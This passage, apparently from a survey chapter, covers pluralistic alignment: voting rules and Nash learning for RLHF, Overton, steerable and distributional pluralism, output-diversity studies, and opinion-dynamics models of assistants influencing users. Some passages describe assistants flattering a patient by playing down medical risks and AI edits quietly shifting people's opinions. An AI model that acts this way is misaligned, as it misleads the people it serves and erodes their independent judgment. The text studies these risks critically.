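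If the assistant had to give the same answer every time, this rule would choose B, which gives the sixty 0.2, because A and C each leave one group with nothing. But a policy can mix answers. If we ignore the penalty, the best mix uses A 44% of the time and B 56% of the time, so each group gets an average of 0.56. The sixty do much better than with B alone, although any particular patient still receives only one of the two answers.

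The calculation assumes that a utility of 0.2 means the same for both groups, and comparisons cannot establish this. Adding 1 to every reward for the forty leaves all predicted choices unchanged, because predictions depend only on differences between rewards. But the sixty would then be the worse-off group, and the rule would choose A every time. The developer therefore has to set a common scale before anyone can tell which group is worst off. The developer also has to decide how many groups to look for, and a tiny group that dislikes every answer could determine what everyone else receives.

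### Nash learning from human feedback

Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, avoid giving each answer a single score. They train a model that takes two answers and predicts the chance that a randomly chosen person prefers the first. They then look for the policy that does best against its toughest opponent:

max over π of min over π′ of P(π beats π′).

Here P is the chance that a random person prefers an answer from π to one from a rival policy π′. The solution is a Nash equilibrium, in which neither player can gain by changing policy alone. (It is unrelated to the Nash product used in bargaining.) For a single question and without a penalty for drifting, the equilibrium gives the same result as a voting rule called maximal lotteries.

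In the 60/40 example, Nash learning always gives answer A, because A beats every alternative, so the forty never get the answer they prefer. The method therefore does not protect a minority when a majority agrees on one answer.

It mixes answers when majorities go round in a circle. Imagine a different panel, in which forty members rank the answers A, B, C, thirty-five rank them B, C, A, and twenty-five rank them C, A, B. A beats B by 65 to 35, B beats C by 75 to 25, and C beats A by 60 to 40. Whichever answer the assistant always gave, a majority would prefer a different one. The equilibrium gives A 50% of the time, B 20% and C 30%. Against a rival that always answered C, for example, this mix would win

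0.5 × 0.40 + 0.2 × 0.75 + 0.3 × 0.50 = 0.50

of the time. The result is the same against A and B, so no rival can beat the mix. The shares are not proportional to the number of people who rank each answer first. They depend on the margins of the three contests.

Munos and colleagues also show that the mix is more stable. In a similar three-way example with groups of almost equal size, a tiny change in their sizes makes ordinary RLHF switch from always giving one answer to always giving another, while the Nash solution changes only slightly. Stability matters less to the patient, who may receive a different recommendation from her neighbour with the same illness purely by chance.

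### How much average utility can be lost

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, compare these methods by a modest standard, which is whether people are satisfied on average. They define the distortion of a method as

the highest average utility that any permitted policy could achieve ÷ the average utility of the policy the method produces,

taken for the worst possible population. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 4 means that the method may deliver only a quarter of what was possible. In the 60/40 example, the ratio for the Borda winner is 60/52, or 1.15. The distortion is much larger because it allows for populations far less favourable than this one.

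The analysis assumes that people choose somewhat randomly, and β again measures how reliably they pick what is better for them. If β is 5, a person who values one answer at 1 and another at 0 picks the first more than 99% of the time. For large β, the bounds are roughly as follows.

| Method | Free to move away from the starting model | Required to stay close to it |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF | At least β, at most β²/4 | At least exponential in β, and sometimes unlimited |
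| Nash learning | β/2 | β/2 |
| Any method with one comparison per person | At least β/2 | At least β/2 |

The exact bound for Nash learning is (β/2) × (1 + e^−β)/(1 − e^−β). When β is 5, this is about 2.5, so the method guarantees about 39% of the best average utility. The corresponding upper bound for RLHF, when it is free to move, is the square of the Nash learning bound, so RLHF guarantees only about 16%.

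No method can avoid all distortion, because a strong preference produces only slightly more votes than a moderate one. Suppose a fifth of patients value one answer at 1 and every other answer at 0. The other four-fifths value that answer at 0 and each of the rest at 0.1. With β at 5, every contest comes out almost even. The first answer has an average utility of 0.2 and each of the others only 0.08, but the developer can't identify the better answer from the win rates.

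RLHF does worse than this minimum for two reasons. The first is that it compares answers indirectly, by how each does against the average candidate. Gölz and colleagues bound the gap between win rates and utilities twice, once for the Borda winner and once for the best answer, so the loss can enter twice. A Nash policy must at least tie with every permitted rival, including the policy with the highest average utility, so its proof needs this bound only once.

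The second reason applies when the policy has to stay close to the starting model. Suppose most comparisons involve an answer *c* that the starting model almost never gives. The reward model then fits those comparisons well but is less accurate on *a* and *b*, which are rarely compared with each other. If a tiny minority loves *b*, and most people mildly prefer *a* to *b* but love *c*, then *b* can get a higher reward than *a*. The policy can't move far enough from the starting model to give *c* often, so it mostly has to choose between *a* and *b*, and it favors *b* even though most people prefer *a*. Nash learning avoids this mistake because it uses the direct comparison between *a* and *b*.

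This example depends on a large mismatch between the answers people compare and the answers the starting model gives. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad RLHF can be when the two match. That case is realistic, because developers often ask people to compare the model's own answers. The analysis also covers only one question at a time and leaves out generalisation to new ones. The bounds give a reason to prefer Nash learning, but they don't show how much average utility real chatbots lose. They are also a poor guide to fairness, since A has the best average utility in the 60/40 example but leaves 40 people with nothing.

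### A slate of answers with a guarantee

A rule can select several options instead of one winner. *Generative Social Choice* (2023) describes a process that turns many people's written opinions into a slate, or short list, of statements that represents the participants proportionally. The process uses a language model to predict how much a given participant would agree with a new statement, and to write a statement that a given group would agree with as much as possible.

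Suppose the insurer wants five statements from its 100 panel members. The process looks for a statement that a group of 20 members would strongly support, adds it to the slate, and sets those 20 aside. It then repeats this with the remaining members until everyone has a statement. In the 60/40 example, the 60 would normally get three statements and the 40 would get two.

The guarantee builds on justified representation. With *n* people and *k* statements, any group of at least *n/k* people who all agree with some statement must include at least one person who agrees with something on the slate. The process satisfies a stronger version. It assigns each statement to about *n/k* people so that no group of at least *n/k* people can find another statement that all of them would rate at or above some level, while each of them rates their assigned statement below that level. If *n/k* is 20, twenty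 people with a shared view can count on having it represented, but a group of ten has no such guarantee.

*AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) describes this as the only method so far with provable guarantees of representation, and contrasts it with the Habermas Machine, which has none. But the proof assumes that the language model does both tasks well. If the model wrongly predicts how Catholic patients feel about a statement on hospice, it may assign them to a statement they reject. The sequel, *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation* (2025), allows for inaccurate predictions and for statements of different lengths, and shows that the guarantee weakens as the errors grow.

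A slate also gives the insurer five statements but no rule for the assistant to follow. Conitzer and colleagues suggest that a chatbot could combine several winning answers into a list of typical replies. The woman would then read both A and B, which might help her or leave her as undecided as before.

### Taking turns

Groups can also share a system by each getting their way at different times. In *Pluralistic Alignment Over Time* (2024), Klassen, Alamdari and McIlraith call this temporal pluralism and argue that in some cases a system may be able to reflect conflicting values only over time. They suggest turn-taking and queuing as possible models.

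Suppose the insurer can fund one new service a year. Patients want night nurses, clinicians want more scans, and each group values its own choice at 1 and the other's at 0. If the groups take turns, one gets nothing each year, but both have had their choice after two years. Whether this counts as fair depends on whether the insurer combines groups or years first. Turn-taking scores 0 if the insurer takes the worse-off group's value in each year and then adds up the years, but 1 if it adds up each group's values over both years and then takes the lower total. Klassen and colleagues acknowledge that developers could combine people and times in either order, and they leave the question of which scheme is best to future work.

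Unlike a lottery, turn-taking keeps track of who has already lost, so it works best when the same people return. The woman with cancer may ask about ending treatment only once, and knowing that the next patient will get the answer she wanted would not console her. People's values can also change while they wait. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) notes that a mix of answers that was pluralistic at one time may not be so later.

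### Rules and reasons

A vote for B counts the same whether a member thinks hospice would spare the patient pain or would save the insurer money. Many people would want only the first reason to count. Deliberation before the vote can expose bad reasons, but the tally does not record them.

Conitzer and colleagues describe a system that would record some of them. Participants would justify their rankings by saying how well each answer satisfies principles from a fixed list, such as respecting the patient's choice or relieving suffering. The system would learn to rate answers by each principle separately and then combine those ratings, as if the principles were the voters. If cost were the main argument for B, the insurer could see this and give cost less weight or remove it.

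This approach takes reasons into account, but only those on the list. Someone still has to choose the principles and their weights. If the system combines only rankings, Arrow's theorem applies to principles as it does to people, and three principles can produce a cycle just as three groups can.

### Dependence on the options offered

C affects the result under the Borda count even though nobody ranks it first. C is nearly a copy of B, and no member ranks A between them. Social choice theorists call B and C clones. A developer who wanted B to win could add C to the list. A language model could also add it by accident, because language models often produce several versions of one answer. Conitzer and colleagues warn that the Borda count is especially vulnerable to clones.

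The Copeland rule and maximal lotteries do better, since both choose A here with or without C. However, Halpern and colleagues point out that maximal lotteries are robust only to exact copies, and even a very close copy can change the lottery.

They also report a fix for reward models, from Procaccia and co-authors, that gives less weight to answers that closely resemble many others. It works if people hardly distinguish between the similar answers. In the example everyone can tell B from C, so it might not be enough. If A had half the total weight and B and C a quarter each, B would still win. People would prefer B to an answer drawn at random by those weights 57.5% of the time, compared with 55% for A, counting a comparison of an answer with itself as even. The developer also has to choose how to measure similarity, and that choice can affect the result.

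No rule can choose an answer that nobody has put on the list, so the panel still needs a way to add its own.

### Strategic voting

Members who understand the Borda count can exploit it. If 21 of the sixty falsely claim to prefer C to B, B drops 21 points to 119 and A wins with 120. An association could easily organise this by email. Siththaranjan and colleagues likewise conclude that RLHF annotators can have an incentive to misreport their preferences to influence the model.

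Changing the rule can remove the incentive to lie in some cases. Conitzer and colleagues describe three people who rate an answer from 0 to 10. Two give it a 6, and the third thinks it deserves a 3. If the developer takes the average, the third can report 0 and pull the result down from 5 to 4, which is closer to what she wants. If the developer takes the median, the result is 6 whether she reports 3 or 0, so she gains nothing by lying. This works when people disagree about one number on a scale. When they choose among three or more answers, Gibbard and Satterthwaite proved that every reasonable voting rule will sometimes reward a false vote.

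People can manipulate a vote more easily if they know the rule and can guess how others will vote. Hired annotators who see random pairs of answers don't know the rule and can't guess the other votes, and most have little at stake. Members of the insurer's panel could manipulate the vote more easily, because the insurer has published the rule and they have spent three weekends hearing one another's views. Keeping the rule secret would make manipulation harder, but it would prevent patients from checking how the insurer counted their votes.

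## Training models to represent more than one view

A voting rule gives the insurer a single assistant, which will answer in a way some patients voted against. The insurer could instead ask for an assistant that represents several views. In *Position*, Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) define three ways a model can do this, and a model that succeeds at one can fail at the others.

### Three definitions of a pluralistic model

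*Overton pluralism* means showing the whole range of reasonable answers. The name comes from the "Overton window", a political term for the ideas that the public finds acceptable at a given time. For a question *x*, the window is

W(x) = all the answers *y* that are reasonable for *x*,

and a model M is Overton-pluralistic if M(x) = W(x). Its response contains every answer in the window and none from outside it. Sorensen and colleagues call an answer reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a significant part of the population would agree with it. When the woman asks whether to stop chemotherapy, such an assistant would explain the case for another round, the case for hospice and the case for waiting until she has seen her oncologist.

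*Steerable pluralism* means answering from a requested view. The model receives a question *x* and an attribute *a*, such as a value, a culture or a school of thought, and its response M(x, a) must faithfully reflect *a*. If the woman asks how a Catholic chaplain would think about her choice, the answer should follow from Catholic teaching.

*Distributional pluralism* means giving each answer as often as a population would. For a population G, the condition is

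P_M(y | x) = P_G(y | x) for every answer *y*,

where the left side is the chance that the model gives the answer and the right side is the share of people who would give it. A single response may contain only one view, so the spread appears only over many responses.

Suppose a survey asks adults what they would do in the woman's position. Half would continue chemotherapy, 30% would choose hospice and 20% would leave it to their doctor. A model that answers the same question many times gives these answers 90%, 8% and 2% of the time. The total variation distance adds up the differences and halves the sum:

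½ × (|0.50 − 0.90| + |0.30 − 0.08| + |0.20 − 0.02|) = 0.40.

The model would have to change 40% of its answers to match the population, but it would still pass a test that compared only the most common answer.

A model can also match a population's overall views exactly while making large errors about the groups within it. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) gives a hypothetical example in which 80% of one group and 20% of another group of the same size favour an option, but the model reverses the two figures. The overall figure is 50% for both the people and the model, so the distance between them is zero, but the distance within each group is 0.60.

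The definitions can conflict. An assistant that lists every view in every response cannot also vary its responses to match the share of people who hold each view.

### Benchmarks that keep several scores

Most benchmarks measure progress towards one objective. Sorensen and colleagues propose three kinds that measure several separately.

A *multi-objective* benchmark reports a model's score on each objective, such as helpfulness and harmlessness. It ranks one model above another only if the first is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. If one assistant is more accurate and another is clearer, neither ranks higher until the insurer decides how much clarity matters relative to accuracy.

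A *trade-off steerable* benchmark tests whether one model can move between objectives on request. If F is a set of trade-offs and M_f is the model when steered towards trade-off *f*, the score can be the sum of f(M_f) over all *f* in F. An assistant that writes excellent short answers but cannot be thorough when asked would lose points. Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that such a benchmark assumes values can be traded against each other, which many philosophers who believe in plural values deny.

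A *jury-pluralistic* benchmark estimates how much each member of a chosen jury would like an answer, then combines the estimates with a stated formula. One family of formulas has a setting, α, that controls how strongly inequality is penalised. The result is the average of the estimates at α = 0 and their geometric mean at α = 1, and it approaches the lowest estimate as α grows. In the earlier panel of sixty and forty, answer A has the higher average (0.60 to 0.52), but answer B has the higher geometric mean (0.38 to 0) because the forty get nothing from A. The insurer still has to choose α, but everyone can see which value it chose.

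### Whether standard training narrows a model's answers

A language model first learns to predict text written by many people, which rewards it for reproducing how often they say different things. RLHF does not reward this, so Sorensen and colleagues hypothesize that standard alignment training can reduce distributional pluralism.

Sorensen and colleagues compared models' answers with public survey data before and after alignment training, using a distance that is 0 when the two distributions of answers match. For Google's Gemma 7B, the distance from Americans' answers rose from 0.36 to 0.52. For OpenAI's GPT-3, it rose only from 0.40 to 0.42, and GPT-3's answers to a personality questionnaire moved closer to people's. The researchers advise caution about that exception because they could not confirm that the two GPT-3 models were the same system before and after training.

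Later work supports the hypothesis for questions with fixed answers. *Spectrum Tuning* (2025) reports that Gemma and Qwen models trained to follow instructions gave less accurate probabilities than their original versions in all ten comparisons. Its training method, which aims to restore the range of answers, usually produced the most accurate probabilities.

The loss can come from different stages of training. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) followed two lines of models through the same three stages. Think lost most of its diversity when it learned from sample answers, while Instruct lost most of its diversity when it learned from preferences between answers. Reinforcement learning then increased the diversity of meaning in Think's answers on most tasks. Models that went straight to reinforcement learning, skipping the first two stages, kept a median of 94%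 of their original diversity.

The best-known evidence on open-ended writing comes from *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), in which Jiang, Chai and colleagues collected 50 answers from each model to each of 100 requests, such as "Write a metaphor about time". They used software to convert each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then compared the lists on a scale where 1 is the highest similarity. In 79% of cases, one model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Different models also gave similar answers, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. Two Qwen models wrote the same motto for a self-help page, word for word.

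Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, dispute what these numbers show. Any two answers to the same request share a topic, so the similarity of about 0.11 between answers to unrelated requests is a poor baseline for judging whether 0.8 is extreme. They instead looked at pairs that answer the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs had a similarity above 0.8. The pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so part of the effect remains.

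Neither team has a human comparison, so nobody knows whether people's answers would be more varied. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect one in a small pilot, but suspected that language models had written most of the submissions. People have compared time to a river since antiquity, so a model that does so may be accurately reproducing what people write. Jiang and colleagues leave open whether the similarity comes from the original training text, alignment training or something else. They studied finished models, so their results cannot show that alignment training caused it.

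They do suggest how it could. They had 25 people rate each answer and found that reward models' scores matched people's average ratings less closely when answers were about equally good or when people disagreed. If a reward model scores one of two equally good answers higher, training can push the model to favour that one.

When a model's answers vary less from one to the next, each answer can also contain more variety. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (2024) observes that aligned models write longer answers, which may combine information that the original model spread over several. Some narrowing is also welcome, such as the loss of wrong answers to a mathematics problem.

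A developer may be able to recover some variety without retraining the model. When Schaeffer and colleagues reworded their requests, for example by telling the model to be a poet who avoids clichés, the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of the answers they could classify. But more answers were impossible to classify, and the number of distinct ideas did not clearly rise.

### Modular Pluralism

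*Modular Pluralism* (2024), by Shangbin Feng and co-authors, is an early system designed for all three definitions. It combines a large main model with smaller "community" models.

1. The developer trains each community model on text that represents one perspective or culture.
2. The community models comment on the user's question.
3. The main model uses the comments in one of three ways, which *Pluralistic Alignment for Healthcare* (2025) describes. For Overton pluralism it summarises all of them. For steerable pluralism it picks one and bases its answer on that. For distributional pluralism the system combines the probabilities that the community models give to each possible answer.

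The insurer could add a model trained on hospice nurses' writing without retraining the main one. Feng and co-authors argue that several small models add little computation when the main model is many times their size. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) objects that consulting several models makes the system slower and more complex, and it trains a single model to give several perspectives instead.

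The system also needs enough writing from each community. Patients who are too ill to post online may leave little text to train on, and a model trained on what their relatives write would represent the relatives' views, not the patients'.

### VISPA

VISPA changes the internal state of one model while it writes, instead of using community models. A language model represents the text it processes as lists of numbers called activations. In *VISPA*, Zheng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) look for a direction in these activations that corresponds to each human value.

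1. **Selection.** A separate model scores how relevant each of 31 values is to the question. The list includes tradition, benevolence, individualism, Ubuntu and honour. The system keeps the six highest.
2. **Steering.** The developer has already prepared pairs of texts that share a context and differ only in their stance on a value, and has learned a direction *v* from them. While the model writes, the system changes its activations *h* to h + λv, where λ is the strength of the push. A small classifier helps to find the smallest push that brings out the value.
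3. **Separate drafts.** The system writes one draft for each value, because pushing in several directions at once weakens each value and makes the model unstable.
4. **Combination.** A main model summarises the drafts, uses the one that fits a requested view, or combines the answer probabilities behind them.

Zheng and colleagues tested VISPA on VITAL, a set of health questions on which people's values differ. The table shows the average share of the relevant values that the answers covered, for four of the seven main models.

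| Main model | Unmodified | Modular Pluralism | VISPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 20.8% | 15.4% | 35.9% |
| LLaMA3-8B | 18.9% | 24.5% | 30.7% |
| Gemma-7B | 38.6% | 22.2% | 43.8% |
| ChatGPT | 26.7% | 18.1% | 34.9% |

VISPA covered more of the relevant values than the other two with all seven main models, but it still missed more than half of them on average. Modular Pluralism covered less than the unmodified model with six of the seven, which suggests that summarizing several comments can lose views the main model would have mentioned on its own. A simpler method, in which one model is prompted to play different roles, did better than VISPA on both Qwen models in the test.

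Selecting values automatically improved coverage only slightly. With LLaMA2-7B, coverage was 34.0% with six randomly chosen values and 35.9% with the selected ones. Selection helped more in matching survey answers, reducing the distance from 0.279 to 0.183.

One of their examples, about destroying an oil rig to save 100 babies from dying of cancer, shows how the list of values limits the result. The benchmark's list of relevant values includes environmental protection and property rights. VISPA selected benevolence, justice, virtue ethics, "harmfulness", utilitarianism and achievement, none of which clearly covers the environment or the owner's property rights. The cancer patient might likewise get a utilitarian draft and a virtue-ethics draft, with no mention of dying at home.

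### Training on a population's answers

A developer with survey data can train a model directly on the share of people who gave each answer. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (Jo, 2026) tests this with a small model from Meta and about 1,500 American opinion questions. Jo trained the model on 70% of the questions and kept 15% for the final test. He measured error with Wasserstein distance, which takes into account how far apart the answers are, so confusing "top priority" with "should not be done" counts as a larger error than confusing it with "important".

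The average distance was 0.22 before training. Afterwards it was 0.12 on the training questions and 0.13 on the new ones, so nearly all of the gain carried over. Part of the original distance came only from how confident the model was in its answers. Jo could reduce the distance to 0.17 just by rescaling the original model's probabilities, without changing which answers were more likely.

Training on one topic also improved the match on almost every other topic. Training on questions about COVID-19 or politics helped most with questions about trust in institutions, which is plausible because opinions on these topics tend to correlate.

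Short free-text answers were harder. On questions from the game show *Family Feud*, such as naming something people read besides books, the total variation distance on new questions fell by only 0.07, to 0.67. The model also got worse at other tasks. When asked for a joke, it gave the set-up but no punchline, and it left about one story in three unfinished. The model trained on opinion questions could still hold an ordinary conversation but lost some general knowledge.

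The experiment used one model with a billion parameters, which is very small by current standards. The new opinion questions also came from the same surveys as the training questions, so the model's success on them does not show that it could predict opinion in another country or after a political crisis. An insurer that wanted to simulate survey answers could train a separate model for that without changing its assistant for patients.

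### Choosing a definition for the task

Distributional pluralism suits a survey simulator. For example, an insurer might want to know whether a question divides people before it pays for a real survey, and a simulator that always gives the most popular answer can't show this.

The same property would be a fault in a medical assistant. Suppose 55% of physicians would recommend hospice in a particular case and 45% another round of treatment. An assistant that matched those proportions would sometimes give two identical patients opposite recommendations by chance. An oncologist can explain her reasons for a recommendation and answer for them, but an assistant that picks at random has no reason for choosing one answer over the other. This difference remains even if, as a defender could argue, patients' advice already depends on which oncologist is on duty.

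Always giving the majority's recommendation would remove the lottery but give every patient the same leaning. With Overton pluralism, the assistant avoids both problems by telling the woman that physicians disagree and why. If she then said that she cares most about being at home, steerable pluralism would let the assistant work through what that priority implies. But a patient in an emergency may not need three perspectives and would be better served by a clear instruction to call an ambulance.

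A developer also has to test the model in the role it will have. Chandak and colleagues found that models often acknowledged values on both sides of a clinical dilemma, yet recommended the same option almost every time. *Arbiters of Ambivalence* (2025) similarly reports that models gave balanced answers to open questions but took firm positions when they acted as judges, even on matters of taste such as whether to watch sports on television. An assistant that explains both sides well could still heavily favor one if the insurer used it to approve claims.

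### Who decides what is reasonable

The assistant will omit a view that many patients hold if the Overton window is too narrow, and will present a quack cure as one option among several if it is too wide. Sorensen and colleagues suggest setting the window by surveying people and requiring a minimum level of support, possibly with added restrictions for safety. Their definition also distinguishes reasonable answers from correct ones, meaning those that the evidence settles or almost everyone accepts. The assistant could therefore present hospice and chemotherapy as matters of choice while stating plainly that a herbal diet does not shrink tumours.

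Model providers currently determine much of the range of political views their models express. *POW* (2025), by Azzopardi and Moshfeghi, tested which political positions models would express and found that some providers' models voiced a wider range than others'. Most models seemed unable to argue for the authoritarian left or the liberal right. Making a model politically neutral does not ensure that it represents more views. According to *Coordinates of Capability* (2026), Poole-Dayan and co-authors found that models which covered more viewpoints tended to score somewhat lower on political neutrality.

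A better check would be to ask the people whose views the assistant claims to present. Wu and Bodhwani classified 70 works and found only four that met their criteria for testing Overton pluralism against human judgments. All four used a general population, and none tested whether people from a particular country or group found their own views in the answers. The insurer could cheaply ask religious patients whether they recognise their reasons in the assistant's account.

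### Stereotypes and flattery

Steering a model by group can lead it to stereotype people. An assistant told that the woman is Catholic might assume she opposes stopping treatment, although many Catholics accept hospice. Sorensen and colleagues warn that broad attributes can hide differences among the people they describe, and Wu and Bodhwani add that a model that responds strongly to a group label may simply be exaggerating real differences.

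Describing a person's values, instead of the group they belong to, should reduce this risk. *VALUEFLOW* (Kim, Hyeon and colleagues, 2026) builds a profile of a person's or group's values from their writing and steers a model to express each value at a chosen strength. In one test, profiles raised the accuracy of Microsoft's Phi-4 in predicting survey answers, for the attribute of religion, from 44.5% to 57.4%. Kim and colleagues also found that models respond unevenly when told to express a value more or less strongly, so a model may not express a value at the strength requested.

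A profile that the assistant builds itself can lead to flattery again. If the woman's messages sound hopeful, the assistant could infer that she values optimism and play down the risks. It would then satisfy a loose reading of steerable pluralism while misleading her. Developers can limit this by letting a requested view change the advice but not the facts. They could test this by asking the assistant for the same survival figure under twenty different value profiles and treating any difference as an error. The assistant could also show the woman her profile and let her correct it, so that she knows whose view she is reading.

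### Limits set for safety

No developer would let users steer a model towards every view, and Sorensen and colleagues accept that some attributes, such as hate speech, may have to be excluded. Distributional pluralism needs limits too, because a model that matches a population will express that population's harmful opinions as often as people hold them. VISPA's list of 31 values includes "toxicity", which the insurer would presumably want to remove before patients used the system.

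Each limit makes the model less representative, and the developer can measure by how much. Suppose safety rules forbid the answer that 20% of people would give, and the model gives the other two answers in their original proportion, 62.5% and 37.5% of the time. Its distance from the population is 0.20, the share of people whose answer it leaves out. The developer could publish that figure with the rule, so that the people whose answer is excluded can see and contest the decision.

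## Modelling how values shift across a population of people and assistants

An assistant that matches a population's answers today may not match them in ten years, because people change their minds and the assistant may influence how. Work on socioaffective alignment examines this influence on one person at a time. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) similarly want developers to govern how an assistant affects a person's preferences over time, for example by checking whether the person would endorse the changes on reflection. But thousands of patients may use such assistants and also talk to one another. Opinion dynamics, the mathematical study of how opinions spread through social networks, can describe the whole group.

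### Averaging and stubbornness

In the simplest model, which Morris DeGroot published in 1974, people repeatedly replace their opinion with a weighted average of their own and other people's:

V(t+1) = W V(t),

where V(t) lists everyone's opinions at step *t*, and each row of W holds one person's weights, which add up to 1.

Suppose a patient thinks the assistant should never recommend hospice (0) and a nurse thinks it always should (1). At each step, both update their opinions to a weighted average of the two. The patient gives her own opinion a weight of 0.8 and the nurse's 0.2, while the nurse gives her own 0.6 and the patient's 0.4. After one step they are at 0.2 and 0.6, and they eventually agree on 1/3. This is closer to the patient's starting view because she gives the nurse's opinion less weight than the nurse gives hers. According to *Recent advances in opinion propagation dynamics*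 (2020), a larger group reaches agreement only if, after some number of steps, at least one person's starting opinion has influenced everybody.

Real groups often go on disagreeing. In 1990, Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen added stubbornness, meaning that people keep giving some weight to their initial opinion. If the patient and the nurse each give it half the weight and average as before with the other half, they settle at different opinions, 0.125 and 0.75. *A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part I* (2017) reports that experiments have supported this model in small and medium-size groups.

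An AI system can also change what people hear from each other. Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, asked nine language models to draft or improve social media posts without changing their meaning. The models still shifted the opinions in the posts, for example in favour of gun control and against atheism. In a Friedkin-Johnsen network, such shifts accumulate, because people respond to edited posts and the AI then edits their responses. Suppose everyone gives 30% of the weight to their starting opinion, and each edit moves a post 10% of the way towards the AI's own position. If the network is symmetrical, average opinion eventually moves

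0.7 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1) = 1.9

times as far as one round of edits would move it. In simulations on a real network of about 80,000 Twitter users, the figure reached 8.9 when 60% of users had the AI edit their posts. Tsirtsis and colleagues estimated the editing bias from a model's actual output, but they chose the users' stubbornness and starting opinions, so 8.9 is not a forecast for any platform.

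### An assistant that trails behind its user

Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, give every person in a simulated population a personal assistant and let the world around them change. The three researchers work at Google DeepMind. They represent a person's values as a point V in a space with many dimensions. A second point, M, is the assistant's profile of those values. A third, E, is the set of values that would serve the person best in the current environment. At each step,

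change in V = random exploration + pull of neighbours + α(M − V) + w(E − V),

change in M = λ(V − M).

Here *w* is how fast people learn from their environment and λ is how fast the assistant updates its profile.

Tomašev and colleagues call α "alignment strength", but in these equations it measures how strongly the assistant pulls its user towards the profile, so their results about strong "alignment" are about strong influence. They acknowledge that the term is not standard and that α could be seen as a type of AI influence. They reason that people trust an assistant that acts consistently on their values, and that this trust gives it influence. But an assistant that did exactly what its user asked and never influenced her would have an α of zero, although most people would call it well aligned.

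The pull resembles stubbornness, but it draws people towards a trailing average of their past values instead of their first opinion. Suppose the woman with cancer wanted every possible treatment in January but by June cares more about being at home. If the assistant's profile still mostly reflects the earlier months, its advice will tend to pull her back towards treatment.

To solve the equations, Tomašev and colleagues use mean-field analysis, which describes a large population by its average behaviour, ignoring individual random variation. If everyone faces the same environment and linked people influence each other equally, the social influences cancel out in the average. For example, the patient and the nurse move equally far towards each other, which leaves their average unchanged. The average person then behaves like a single user with a single assistant, whatever the shape of the network.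 However, nobody may actually hold the average position, as can also happen with averaged ratings.

### How far people fall behind

Suppose the environment moves a distance *v* in the same direction at every step. After a while, the user and the profile move at that speed too, each a fixed distance behind the environment.

1. The profile moves by λ(V − M) per step. This must equal *v*, so the profile is v/λ behind the user.
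2. The assistant therefore pulls the user back by α × v/λ at every step.
3. To keep up, the user's learning must cover both the drift and this pull, so w(E − V) = v + αv/λ.

Dividing by *w* gives the user's distance from the environment:

E − V = (α + λ)/(λw) × v.

The table uses the simulations' default values, λ = 0.1, w = 0.05 and v = 0.002. The last column comes from the same equations, but applied to one sudden change in an otherwise constant environment.

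| Assistant's pull (α) | Distance behind | Steps behind | Steps to close half the gap after a sudden change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.04 | 20 | 14 |
| 0.1 | 0.08 | 40 | 25 |
| 0.5 | 0.24 | 120 | 80 |

A faster-learning assistant does less harm. With α at 0.5, raising λ from 0.1 to 0.5 reduces the distance from 0.24 to 0.08.

The user may not notice that anything is wrong. In these equations, people use the assistant less the further its profile is from their own values, but the profile is only v/λ, or 0.02, behind them in all three rows. With the default settings, they would use it 99.8% of the time, even when their values and the profile are both far behind the world. Tomašev and colleagues call this a "trust trap", and add that flattery would make it harder to escape by hiding even the small gap between the profile and the user's values.

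They also prove that, under steady drift, the total error rises with α, so any fixed pull above zero increases the error. This follows largely from their setup. The assistant supplies no new information and saves no time, and its profile is always further behind than the user, so under steady drift its pull can only hold people back.

The simulations usually move the environment in a random direction at each step, so many of the moves cancel out. With no assistant and no other source of randomness, the typical distance would then be about 0.006 instead of 0.04. The table therefore applies to a world that keeps changing in one direction, as when a population ages.

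### Recovery after a shock

Tomašev and colleagues also simulated sudden changes like those an ecological crisis or a technological breakthrough might cause. The standard population had 1,000 people with 60 dimensions of values, 40 shared by everyone and 20 specific to a local group. After a shock of 0.8 units, they counted the steps until average utility (how well people's values suited the environment) returned to 90% of its level before the shock. Recovery took longer as α rose, and was especially slow when α was above 0.25 and λ below 0.1.

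In a smaller experiment, a shock of 1.5 units hit two populations at step 30 of a 150-step run. The population with an α of 0.1 recovered quickly. Tomašev and colleagues describe the one with an α of 0.5 as trapped, because it stayed far from the new environment while people kept using their assistants heavily.

"Trapped" may be too strong. With the default settings, the equations imply that about 37% of the gap would remain at the end of such a run, compared with 6% for the weaker pull. After 400 steps, about 4% would remain under the stronger pull. The paper's stability theorem shows that, for any positive settings, the effect of a single shock eventually fades. If each step were a week, though, 400 steps would take nearly eight years, far too long for the woman with cancer.

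The proposed remedy is adaptive alignment, in which the assistant's pull weakens when its user is far from the environment and returns when she has caught up:

change in α = −ηα × (distance between V and E)² + κ(target α − α),

where η sets how quickly the pull weakens and κ how quickly it returns. In a simulated shock, a constant α of 0.8 held the user near obsolete values, while the adaptive version released her. But if the assistant kept updating its profile slowly, the profile stayed near the old values and pulled her back once α had recovered. Raising λ at the same time prevented this, though Tomašev and colleagues warn that rapid adjustments could make a real system swing back and forth.

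The assistant also needs to know E, which is a harder problem. The insurer's developer would have to decide which values suit a dying woman before it could tell whether she had adapted to her situation. Tomašev and colleagues accept that a real system would have to rely on substitute signals. If the insurer chose the signal, it might count accepting hospice as successful adaptation. Letting the woman correct her profile would raise λ without anyone having to estimate E.

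### Value lock-in

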